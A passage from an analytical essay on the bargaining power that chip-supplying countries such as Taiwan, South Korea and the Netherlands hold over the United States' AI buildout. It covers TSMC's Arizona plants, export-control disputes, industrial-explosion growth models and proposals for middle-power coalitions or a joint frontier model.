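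China might not overtake the United States in that year. According to the Carnegie study, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025 and China had 14 per cent. It projects that China will make 1 to 2 per cent as many AI chips as the United States in 2026, if chips designed by American companies count as American. A leader that far ahead in computing power can wait longer than a close race between AI models would suggest, though China could still gain ground in robots and factories.

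A year's delay also costs a data centre's owner less than the 30 per cent that the earlier bargaining example assumed for the leader. In the Carnegie model, opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of its lifetime value. That figure leaves out any lasting damage to the country's position in an AI race, so the true cost to the leader is higher.

Other suppliers are useful mainly when only one host stops selling. Samsung could make some of the processors TSMC now makes, but its customers would have to redesign their chips for its process, which usually takes more than a year. TSMC plans to start 3-nanometre production at its second Japanese plant in 2028, according to TrendForce, which would give it another source outside Taiwan. (Names such as "3-nanometre" are labels for generations of chipmaking, with smaller numbers for newer ones.) In both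 cases the United States would be replacing one host with another. It has no alternative to ASML's lithography machines, though the machines already installed would keep working as long as it had parts and engineers to maintain them.

### Chip plants in Arizona

The United States has gone furthest in moving chipmaking to its own soil. TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. It now plans to invest $265 billion in 12 American chipmaking and packaging facilities, according to a July 2026 government press release on the NIST website. President Trump gave the figure as $365 billion at a ceremony on 4 December, and TSMC corrected it. The table uses the timetable from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

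| Arizona plant | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First | N4 (4-nanometre class) | Since late 2024 |
| Second | N3 | Second half of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16 | By the end of the decade |
| Fifth, begun in December 2026 | Not specified | No date announced |

The fourth plant was at the stage of site preparation in July, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*.

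A chip plant needs much more work after its building is finished. TSMC completed the structure of its second plant in 2025, about two years before it expects volume production. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*, engineers first check that temperature, pressure and humidity are stable, then move in the production tools, and need months to make the first group of tools work together. After installation, qualifying the lines and raising output can take up to another year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025). Customers also have to test their own designs on the new line.

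Pressure from buyers can speed up construction a little. Focus Taiwan (2026) reports that TSMC moved the second plant's start from 2028 to the second half of 2027 after American customers urged it to hurry. That saves perhaps six months to a year on a project that began more than six years ago.

TSMC's first Arizona plant produces a proportion of usable chips comparable to that of its plants in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. Quality therefore seems to be less of an obstacle than many people expected. Arizona will have around 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips when all the announced plants are complete, according to the same page.

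In an emergency, 30 per cent could help a great deal. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026 for phones, tablets and watches, and the American government could order a plant on its territory to make AI processors first. But TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026. Until that plant opens, most AI processors made in Arizona will probably still need packaging in Taiwan, so by the rule of the scarcest part they add little to the American fallback. TSMC's research and many of its most experienced engineers are also in Taiwan.

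### Tariffs as pressure to move

Washington also uses tariffs to draw plants to the United States. In January 2026 it put a 25 per cent duty on some advanced processors but exempted those for American data centres, which are the main buyers. As a result, $143.2 billion of computer imports largely escaped the duty in the first half of the year, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. The exemption shows that the United States still depends heavily on these imports, and until it has another source, American data-centre builders would bear most of any tariff on them.

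The threat of a later tariff works differently, because companies can avoid it by building American plants now. The Commerce Department was due to report by 1 July on whether to keep the data-centre exemption, but had published nothing by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that chip companies producing in the United States would pay no duty and that others should expect one (The Korea Times, 2026, *Lutnick*). He gave no rate or starting date. Samsung is building an advanced plant in Texas, and SK Hynix broke ground in August on a memory-packaging plant in Indiana costing more than $4 billion, according to the Korean news site iNews24.

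Estimates of what the United States would lose by ending the exemption differ widely. Stan cites a study by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which estimates a loss of $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs, with about $450 billion of planned capacity cancelled, delayed or built abroad. The association represents large technology companies that would pay the tariff. In the Carnegie model, a 20 per cent tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60 per cent of it, would cost a 100-megawatt data centre $172 million, less than 2 per cent of its lifetime value. If the Carnegie estimate is closer to the truth, Washington could carry out a moderate version of its threat without stopping the buildout.

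It is hard to tell how many plants the tariffs have attracted. The American government credits January's trade deal for TSMC's latest $100 billion, while TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, mentioned strong demand from American customers, and both may have contributed. Under the deal, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States and Taiwan's government is to guarantee another $250 billion in credit, so Taiwan is helping to finance plants that will weaken its own leverage over the leader.

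### Taiwan's limits on exporting new processes

Taiwan tries to keep its newest chipmaking at home through a practice called *N-2*, under which TSMC's foreign plants should be two generations behind its best ones in Taiwan. In July 2026, after TSMC announced the extra $100 billion, the cabinet said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

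The N-2 rule, which keeps TSMC's overseas fabs two generations behind its fabs in Taiwan, has a weak legal basis. Taiwan's parliament passed a law in 2025 that bars TSMC from exporting its most advanced process and requires government approval for its foreign projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab*. That law would allow a gap of one generation. In December 2026, Wu Cheng-wen, the head of Taiwan's science council, told parliament that no written rule requires two, according to 報新聞's *N-2原則未明文化 吳誠文：明年下半年進1.4奈米* (2026). Premier Cho Jung-tai called the practice a tacit understanding between government and industry. Liu Shu-pin, an opposition legislator, objected that without a legal basis or penalties, companies could leave if Taiwan became unstable.

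Wu said that Taiwan was meeting the two-generation standard because it would begin 1.4-nanometre production in the second half of 2027, when Arizona starts making 3-nanometre chips. But TSMC plans to start volume production of its 1.4-nanometre process, A14, in 2028, so Wu may have meant trial production. On TSMC's dates, Arizona will at first be one full generation behind Taiwan, which has made 2-nanometre chips in volume since late 2025. The gap will be two generations if the intermediate A16 process is counted separately.

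Even a strict two-generation rule would only partly protect Taiwan's position in AI, because it would keep Arizona a few years behind without limiting how much it can produce. Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which fill many of the data centres built in 2025 and 2026, use a 4-nanometre-class process of the kind Arizona already has. The newest process matters more for future chips, and the rule only delays its export. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC may legally make 2-nanometre and A16 chips in the United States once A14 production begins in Taiwan.

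A shortage of engineers may slow the move as much as the law does. Wu said that Taiwan trains about 5,000 people a year to master's or doctoral level in semiconductor-related fields, and that this is not enough. Cho said Taiwan could not supply all the staff for plants abroad.

### Plants built by AI and robots

An AI leader might eventually replace its hosts' factories with new ones built by machines. In his Forethought essay, Davidson estimates that the stock of machines and buildings could double about once a year after AI matches human abilities, which is close to Binder's estimate. At that rate, $1 trillion of equipment would become $8 trillion in three years, compared with roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the world today. But the leader would not need to replace all of that capital. TSMC's 12 American facilities will cost $265 billion, so a rich country could afford to copy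 a chokepoint.

Know-how and time are harder to get. A leader cut off from the Netherlands would have to rediscover much of what ASML has learned about lithography. Very capable AI could speed up the research, but a wafer typically spends two or three months in an advanced plant, so each full test of a new production method takes at least that long. The first generation of robots would also have to come from existing factories, many of them in host countries or China, so a leader that ordered its robots only after a dispute began might not get them.

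Davidson at first thought much faster growth, such as a doubling every month, was unlikely immediately after AI reaches human level. He later found it more plausible if an intelligence explosion had come first. Plants built this way are the least certain part of the leader's fallback, but the only part that could replace every host at once.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson's main argument is that a country or bloc that produced more than half of the world's output could stop trading with everyone else and still end up with almost all of it, without fighting a war.

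In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, so a country with twice the output of another keeps twice the output if both grow at the same rate. An industrial explosion would break this pattern, because a larger economy could build more AI and robots and so grow faster. Forethought models the result with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time, and k measures how strongly the size of an economy speeds up its growth. The equation follows from assuming that the growth rate is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. As t approaches 1/(kY₀), the denominator approaches zero and output approaches infinity. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the equation can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth.

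Suppose the leader starts with 60 per cent of world output, everyone else forms a single bloc with the other 40 per cent, and k is 1/600. The leader initially grows at 10 per cent a year and the bloc at about 6.7 per cent.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

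The threshold is half of world output because the other countries can trade with each other. The United States produces about a quarter, and if it cut itself off at that size, the rest of the world could outgrow it. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson reckons that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

The United States and its allies together are already above half. If the threshold applies to the bloc as a whole, the argument favours the hosts, because the bloc may not reach it without them. If the leader has to pass the threshold alone, it will probably need the hosts' factories to do so.

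Breaking with the hosts would hurt the leader's economy, because no country makes everything it needs. In Davidson's illustration, a sudden decoupling cuts output everywhere to a third. The leader still produces more than half of the world's output and then grows faster than the rest. The figure of a third is a guess, and the result depends on both sides losing the same proportion of their output. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while everyone else's fell only from 40 to 20, the leader would no longer produce more than the rest.

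Davidson considers the loss small if growth is fast enough to make it up within weeks. In his equation, cutting output to a third also cuts the growth rate to a third, so getting back to the old level takes 2/(kY₀). That is 20 years for an economy that had been growing at 10 per cent a year, two years at 100 per cent, and about three weeks for one that had been doubling weekly. A leader would therefore be foolish to break with its hosts early in an industrial explosion, but might be willing to do so later.

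He thinks a *gradual decoupling* is more likely. The leader would replace foreign inputs one at a time, so its output would keep growing, though more slowly than with full trade. The Arizona plants would fit that pattern, although nothing suggests that Washington is building them to outgrow its allies. The leader might never need to decouple. If the hosts believed that it could, they might accept trade terms that spared everyone the losses from decoupling and still let the leader pull ahead.

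Davidson's biggest doubt is about *technological diffusion*, the spread of technology to countries that did not invent it. Copying is easier than inventing, which is partly why Japan and China once grew much faster than the United States. Other countries can train their models on the output of American ones and take apart any robot or chip they manage to buy. Hosts would learn even more, because their own factories would make many of the new machines. To prevent diffusion, the American government would have to block sales that its companies badly want to make. It would also have to exclude friendly democracies, and many Americans would dislike that.

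Davidson replies that a small group that had seized power might make the effort, or the United States and its allies might make it together against authoritarian countries, as they already do to some extent with chip exports. He still expects a good deal of diffusion by default. The difference between the two cases matters a great deal to hosts, because in the allied case they would belong to the bloc and share its technology.

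Members of the bloc may not be safe either. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson gives several replies. Members might take the risk anyway, as people who stage coups do. A shared ideology, such as democracy, might hold them together, or they might use AI to make binding promises to one another. A single country would not have this problem, because its government could stop part of it from breaking away.

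He finds the replies about ideology and government the most convincing, but neither is very reassuring for a host. Suppose the leader produces 35 per cent of world output and its allies 25 per cent, giving the bloc 60 per cent. The leader already produces more than half of the bloc's output, so it could outgrow its allies next, and its own government would have no reason to stop it. Shared democracy might restrain the leader, but it did not stop the United States from imposing tariffs on Japan and South Korea or cutting off their access to Anthropic's newest models.

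### Whether one democracy could build alone

By contrast, the Carnegie study concludes that no single democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. Its main practical reason is electricity. AI data centres will probably need more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, while the American grid gained only about 50 gigawatts of steady generating capacity between 2000 and 2023. Companies can install gas turbines beside their data centres, but GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. Large transformers, most of which the United States imports, take more than two years to arrive.

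Domestic politics and the needs of foreign customers add to the difficulty. Many Americans oppose data centres near their homes, and legislators in several states have proposed blocking new ones. Foreign customers often need computers nearby, because some uses of AI need fast responses and some countries require data to stay within their borders. The Gulf states could host some of this computing, but Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

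Most of this applies only to a leader that wants to serve the whole world. A leader that only wanted to stay ahead could ignore foreign data laws and give its scarce electricity to its most important projects. The need for electricity also gives leverage to countries other than the chipmaking hosts. Canada, Finland and India could all take data centres that the United States had no room for, so none of them is indispensable. South Korea, a chipmaking host, is one of the slower places to build, at an estimated 40 months from approval to operation compared with 24 in the United States.

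The chip hosts' real strength is US dependence on them. In a shorter part of their study, Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that the United States relies on its allies for capabilities that no amount of domestic investment could quickly replace. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 per cent of the cost of building a data centre. The researchers did not model how long it would take to replace foreign chip plants, but the Arizona timetable supports their claim.

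The two arguments conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different periods. Davidson's applies once AI and robots can replace most human labour, while Carnegie's concerns the next few years, when people will still build the plants. If progress is ordinary, the United States will probably still need Taiwanese packaging and South Korean memory in 2028, even with Arizona's 3-nanometre plant running at full capacity.

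## Whether hosts could hold out, alone or together

South Korea and Taiwan could each interrupt the American buildout today, but that ability gets them better terms only if Washington thinks they might use it. *Holding out* means delaying or withholding production to obtain better terms. A host can do this in several ways, some much more dangerous to itself than others.

### Refusing, delaying, charging more and hinting

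The most drastic option is to refuse to supply the leader. The host government bans exports to the leader or rejects every licence application, and its own companies lose the sales at once. Because the host government is clearly responsible, the leader's politicians would face strong pressure to retaliate.

A host can disguise a delay more easily than a refusal. A ministry can take three months over a licence that used to take two weeks and blame a shortage of staff. The leader loses time, while the host's companies still get paid eventually. But if the leader believes the excuse, it has no reason to concede anything. The host therefore has to let the leader know the real reason, which makes the delay almost as provocative as a refusal.

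Charging more for exports brings in money but does not stop buyers from getting them. On Bernstein's estimates, Samsung and SK Hynix are selling high-bandwidth memory at a rate of about $65 billion a year, so a 10 per cent export tax would raise about $6.5 billion. Even if five American technology companies paid all of it, their combined capital spending of more than $700 billion would rise by less than 1 per cent. Price caps in the Korean companies' long-term contracts might force them to absorb part of the tax. Seoul could raise money more simply by taxing the chipmakers' record profits, and neither tax would bring it military protection or access to AI models.

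The easiest way for a host to resist is to hint that the leader depends on it. In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the United States could not simply impose export rules on the Netherlands because "the Americans need us too." Such a hint works only if the leader's officials consider the risk of losing the host's cooperation when they decide what to do.

### The Dutch talks over ASML

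Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials for *Challenges to Chokepoints* about their governments' talks between 2022 and 2024. He chose ASML, the world's only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, because it should be the easiest case for the theory that chokepoints give leverage. If ASML gives the Dutch government no influence over Washington, weaker chokepoints probably won't help other governments either.

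The talks were about an older product, deep-ultraviolet immersion machines, which can make chips down to the 7-nanometre class. ASML's only competitor in these machines is Nikon of Japan. The United States wanted to keep the more advanced ones out of China, and the Dutch had good reasons to resist. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. China accounted for 70 per cent of its immersion sales that year.

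| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and asks allies to do the same |
| January 2023 | President Biden raises the immersion machines with Prime Minister Rutte, and the two governments reach an unpublished deal |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires export licences for the most precise immersion machines |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands issues licences that let ASML keep shipping them to China until January 2024 |
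| October 2023 | The US claims control over less precise ASML machines if they are meant for making advanced chips |
| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences for two models |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands puts the less precise machines under its own licensing, and the American claim falls away |
| December 2024 | The US extends its control to ASML machines re-exported from third countries |

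The United States relied on two legal tools. Under its *de minimis* rule, US export law covers a foreign product if its share of American content exceeds a threshold, which Washington set at zero for these machines in October 2023. The *foreign direct product rule*, which Washington used in December 2024, extends export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or software, even if they contain no American parts. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a company that breaks the rule could lose access to American technology, pay fines or have assets seized.

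ASML could hardly escape either rule. The light source in its most advanced machines comes from a subsidiary in San Diego, it has a large research site in Connecticut, and it makes those machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. American law reaches most of what goes into ASML's factory. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI’s future* argues that the United States does not control the most important lever in the AI contest, but that is true only of the factory itself.

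Some of the events look like signs of Dutch leverage. Washington restricted its own companies before asking the Dutch to restrict theirs, and a senior American official called this a "down payment". Five months passed between the deal and the Dutch controls. ASML then shipped 21 immersion machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November, and China's share of its sales for the year doubled to 29 per cent.

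Dylan finds that most of this had other causes. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and Washington would not have restricted American companies unless it expected to slow Chinese chipmaking. The Dutch revoked the licences for the extra shipments soon after the Americans found out about the shipments. Their size had surprised the Dutch government too, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink. One American official said Wennink had responded to American criticism by blaming the Dutch government.

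The interviews are most useful for explaining why the United States waited so long to use the foreign direct product rule, which had been available from the start and which one official called a "pistol on the table". The main reason was the Biden administration's commitment to working with allies instead of coercing them. Some former officials had also worried that allies would redesign their machines without American parts. No former American official interviewed said the United States held back for fear of Dutch retaliation. Several thought in hindsight that they should have moved faster.

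Dylan derives three conditions for leverage from this. The country must control something that the leading powers cannot easily replace. Withholding it must hurt the leading power more than it hurts the country. And the country must be able to withstand escalation for as long as the dispute matters, whether the leading power takes harsher measures in the same field or moves to others, such as finance and defence. The Netherlands had an irreplaceable product, but withholding it would have wrecked ASML's business, and the United States had many more ways to retaliate.

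The condition about cost resembles Nash's rule, under which a threat helps a host if carrying it out would lower the leader's fallback more than the host's. The leader can make threats too, which the condition about escalation covers.

### How far the Dutch case applies

This is a single case, and people who served in a powerful government may not like to admit that they feared a small ally. The Dutch also never threatened to withhold machines from American customers, so the interviews show only that an unspoken threat had no effect, and an explicit threat might have had one.

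A host that supplies the buildout is in a stronger position than the Netherlands was. The United States wanted ASML to stop selling some chipmaking machines to China, and a government with enough legal reach can prohibit a sale without the ally's consent. In a dispute over chips for its own data centres, the United States would want the host to sell, and export rules cannot force a factory to ship. Washington could use the foreign direct product rule to cut off a Korean memory plant from American tools, but the plant would then make even less memory.

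A third difference works against the hosts. An administration that valued its allies was patient with the Dutch for two years, and ASML seems to have had little influence on that decision. A government that cared less about allies would probably have used the rule at once.

A second dispute over the same machines is now testing this. The U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act, would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. The administration could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. After that, the United States would control the allies' exports itself and forbid their companies to service machines in the Chinese plants the bill covers. As introduced, the bill would apply to any foreign product containing chips presumably made with American technology, which in practice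 means almost every modern machine.

China still accounts for about 20 per cent of ASML's sales (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026), or roughly €2.3 billion a quarter based on third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". During a visit to Paris, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the US bill, the MATCH Act, "extremely unwise" (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026).

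In public, though, the Dutch have lobbied against the bill without threatening to withhold machines. In June, while the dispute went on, the Netherlands even joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries in the chip supply chain (Martindale, 2026, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*).

The bill's prospects seem to have depended more on the American company Nvidia than on ASML. Reiners (2026) writes in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that the bill looked unlikely to pass until a November scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips weakened the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had been perhaps the most influential opponent of a hard line on China. In December, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said the bill was too broad and might be delayed until 2027. Dutch lobbying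 may have helped, but a host probably gains more from having an ally in the leading state's politics than from reminding that state how much it needs the host's factories.

### Japan's 2019 controls on South Korea

Japan, unlike the Netherlands, has withheld goods from a partner. In July 2019 it began to require a separate licence for each export to South Korea of three materials for making chips and displays: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for screens. The following month it removed South Korea from its list of trusted export destinations.

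Japan said it was worried about how South Korea handled sensitive goods. Most observers thought Japan was responding to 2018 South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan slowed exports without banning them, and it approved the first shipment of photoresist within about five weeks.

These materials were cheap compared with the chips they were used to make. In 2018, South Korea imported about $67 million of Japanese hydrogen fluoride and exported more than $120 billion of semiconductors. A long stoppage could have been disastrous, but Samsung and SK Hynix found enough material to keep their plants running.

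South Korea's government and chipmakers then paid for substitutes. The Korean company Soulbrain expanded its production of very pure liquid hydrogen fluoride, and SK Materials began mass-producing the gas form in 2020. Imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell to about $36 million in 2019 and $9 million in 2020, 86 per cent below their 2018 level. Japanese suppliers lost much of their best export market because of a dispute they had no part in.

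South Korea found some photoresist outside Japan, including from a Belgian plant part-owned by a Japanese company, but it went on buying most of its supply from Japan. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, describes the episode as coercion that led South Korea to decouple from Japan. That fits hydrogen fluoride much better than photoresist, whose supply Japanese firms still dominate, according to ORF Middle East's *ASML bottleneck*. The two cases differ seemingly because Korean companies already knew how to make hydrogen fluoride and mainly had to make it purer, whereas advanced photoresists depend on recipes that Japanese firms developed with their customers over decades.

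South Korea also escalated the dispute over industrial chemicals. It complained to the World Trade Organization, and Korean consumers boycotted Japanese goods. In August 2019, less than two months into the dispute, Seoul announced that it would leave an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan, which supported both countries' defence against North Korea. It suspended that decision in November under strong American pressure.

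Japan lifted the controls on the three materials in March 2023. Earlier that month, a new South Korean government had announced that a Korean foundation would compensate the forced labourers instead of the Japanese companies. This was close to what Japan wanted, but the controls probably did little to bring it about, since it came almost four years after Japan imposed them, from a president who had other reasons to improve relations.

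Japan's experience suggests that partial withholding can be the worst choice for a host. Its export licences did not hurt South Korea enough to make it give way quickly, but they alarmed it enough to replace what it could. Whether a similar move would suit another host depends partly on how long its product would take to copy. Hydrogen fluoride took about a year to copy, while new memory plants started today would open around the end of the decade.

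### South Korean memory and Taiwanese chipmaking

The table applies Dylan's conditions to the hosts that matter most to the buildout. The judgements are rough and concern a dispute over supplies to the United States in 2026 or 2027.

| Condition | Dutch lithography, 2022–2024 | South Korean memory | Taiwanese chipmaking and packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader cannot easily replace it | Met | Met until about 2028 | Met, and for longer |
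| Losing it costs the leader more than the host | Not met | Possibly met | Uncertain |
| The host can withstand escalation | Not met | Perhaps for a few months | Not met |

South Korea's memory will stay hard to replace until the big new plants open in 2028. American designers could put less memory beside each processor, but this would not help much. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* explains that the amount of memory determines how much of a model fits close to one processor, so a data centre with less memory per processor has to split the model across more of them.

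The cost comparison is closer than it was for ASML. Suppose, as a rough guess, that a year without Korean memory delayed 10 gigawatts of American data centres by a year. At Carnegie's estimate of $550 million for each 100 megawatts, the United States would lose $55 billion. South Korea would lose about $65 billion of sales at the current rate, but its companies could convert some production lines to ordinary memory, which would make their loss much smaller. A lasting setback in the AI race could add far more to the American loss.

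On these numbers a stoppage might well cost the United States more. But a loss of $65 billion is more than 3 per cent of South Korea's annual output, while $55 billion is about 0.2 per cent of America's. Dylan's condition doesn't specify whether to compare dollars or shares of the economy. Dollars are the right measure for dividing a sum of money, but the share of the economy is probably better for judging which government's voters would give up first, and it favours the United States.

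South Korea's main weakness is that the United States could escalate. Washington could refuse to renew the yearly licences for Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China. The MATCH Act as introduced would exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China from its countrywide controls, but Congress could drop that exemption. The United States could also raise tariffs, stop the talks on submarine fuel or reduce its troops in South Korea. Some of these steps would hurt Americans too, since closing the plants in China would make memory even scarcer. But a president could announce most of them in a day, while a memory ban would affect American data centres only gradually because they would have chips in stock.

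South Korea's best option is therefore probably much milder than a ban. When every plant is sold out, the government could encourage its companies to favour buyers from countries that offer South Korea good terms when they allocate new output. No existing customer would lose a delivery it had a contract for. The United States might still object, but it would find it harder to justify withdrawing troops over a Korean company's choice of new buyers than over a ban.

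Taiwan's chips are the hardest of the hosts' products to replace, especially its chip packaging. It is less clear whether a stoppage would hurt the United States or Taiwan more. American data centres would lose most of their supply of new processors, but TSMC earns most of its revenue from American customers, and few other buyers could take their place.

Taiwan would also be the least able to withstand a dispute with the United States. South Korea could probably survive a year of poor relations with Washington, but Taiwan depends on American weapons and on Beijing's belief that the United States might intervene. Even a few weeks of open hostility between Taipei and Washington could tempt China to try a blockade. Washington could put pressure on Taiwan without abandoning it by holding up another arms package, as it already has for other reasons.

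Taiwan's N-2 limits on exporting new processes are a slower form of holding out. They don't affect current deliveries, and Washington has tolerated them so far.

Both governments would also need their companies to cooperate. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between where AI supply companies have their headquarters and where production takes place, and point out that hosting only one of these doesn't give a government control. Taiwan has TSMC's headquarters and its best plants, but the company's Arizona plants are under American jurisdiction and would presumably keep running during a Taiwanese embargo.

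### Pooling chokepoints

If single hosts can't survive American retaliation, they might do better together. *The Future's Not Set*, an essay from June 2026, proposes that middle powers (advanced economies other than the United States and China) pool their chokepoints and use them to negotiate for frontier AI. Its rough list of members comes from Judith Dada's article in The Economist, written after the June cutoff of Anthropic's newest models. The Netherlands would bring ASML, South Korea its high-bandwidth memory, and Japan its chipmaking equipment. Canada and Norway would supply energy, Germany industrial data, and Britain talent and security expertise.

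The essay accepts that ASML alone gave the Dutch almost no leverage, because the United States could escalate in too many other fields. A coalition would have more ways to respond. Chatham House similarly argues for sharing AI resources, because collective action makes it harder to isolate or coerce any one member.

This is a better argument for pooling than the hope of a larger share of the gains from trade. Under the Shapley value, two indispensable hosts get a smaller combined share if they merge into one bargainer. But that calculation leaves out retaliation. A host that can't survive retaliation alone doesn't really have a veto, so it doesn't give one up by merging.

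Pooling would also solve a practical problem for hosts near the start of the supply chain. Most American AI processors are made in Taiwan, so the Netherlands could not slow the buildout much by cutting off plants in the United States. It would also have to stop supplying or servicing TSMC's plants in Taiwan. Japan would face the same problem if it withheld photoresist. Taiwan and South Korea would see an embargo against the United States as an embargo against themselves unless they had agreed to it.

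Dada's list omits Taiwan, which is a serious gap, although Taiwan could hardly risk joining. Some of the listed contributions are also weak, because Canadian energy can replace Norwegian energy and a talented British researcher can move to San Francisco. These members would spread the harm from retaliation more widely, but they would not make it much harder for the United States to build AI without the coalition.

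European allies have successfully defied Washington before. In 1982, according to ChinaTalk, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the sanctions within months. But the Europeans only had to continue what they were doing, and they thought the pipeline was vital to their energy supply. A chip coalition would have to stop profitable sales for a benefit that its voters might find hard to understand.

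### How the leader could split a coalition

At first sight, the United States shouldn't be able to break up a coalition of hosts with different chokepoints by making separate deals with its members one at a time. If it makes a deal with South Korea, it gets memory but still lacks lithography, so the Netherlands can go on blocking the buildout.

If one member of a coalition settles, the remaining members would have to bear all the retaliation. Suppose three indispensable hosts would each gain 30 by holding out, and the leader can do 60 of damage in total to whoever is still resisting. If they stay together, each suffers 20 and comes out 10 ahead. The leader could then offer one of them 12 to settle, which is more than it would gain by holding out. The other two would suffer 30 each and gain nothing, so they would accept almost any offer. The leader would end the dispute by giving up little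 more than 12, instead of the 90 needed to meet all three demands.

Each host can foresee this, and none wants to be the last to settle. They could protect themselves by each paying a deposit that a defector would lose. With deposits of 15, the leader would have to offer the first defector more than 25 to make defecting worthwhile. But governments rarely put large sums beyond their own reach, and a host under military threat might defect anyway.

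The trade agreements of 2025 and 2026 suggest that a coalition would start from a weak position. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan negotiated separately, at different times, for similar tariff rates. South Korea's agreement includes a promise of chip terms no worse than a comparable supplier's. If every host had such a clause, the leader could not win over one host with better terms without improving the terms of all the others. These clauses might be an easier first step than a formal coalition, because each host can ask for one on its own.

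The hosts also have reasons to distrust one another. Japan and South Korea would be two of the most valuable members of any alliance among the hosts, but in 2019 Japan restricted supplies to South Korea over an unrelated dispute. *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that French President Emmanuel Macron said in December that Europe "must show solidarity" when a member state comes under economic pressure. Macron did not say what Europe would do, or whether it would show the same solidarity with South Korea.

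Building up chokepoints could also backfire. Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, compares it to an arms race, in which each country's attempt to make itself safer frightens others into doing the same. In one scenario by European researchers, the Pentagon comes to see the loss of control over ASML's machines as a threat on the scale of nuclear proliferation, and Washington tries to take part in running the company. A coalition that openly planned to withhold chips would give the United States a reason to speed up its own plants, and perhaps to intervene pre-emptively in the hosts' companies.

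*The Future's Not Set* argues that the worst case, a failed coalition, is acceptable because its members would lose little and learn something. That seems too optimistic. The members would have shown the United States that they could not stay together, and each would then have to negotiate alone with the country it had just threatened.

### A joint frontier model

The allies could instead build a frontier model themselves. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years. Leicht warns that the individual figures could be far off but is fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

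| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, with data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments and subsidies to keep voters and industry on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computers until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |

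That comes to about $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what five American companies are spending on capital projects in 2026. Brookings doubts that any coalition of middle powers could come close to American spending. Leicht answers that the project would need less because it would not have to serve billions of customers while developing the model. If all went well, it might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch. Each six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the price, according to Reed (2026), a summary of an interview with Leicht.

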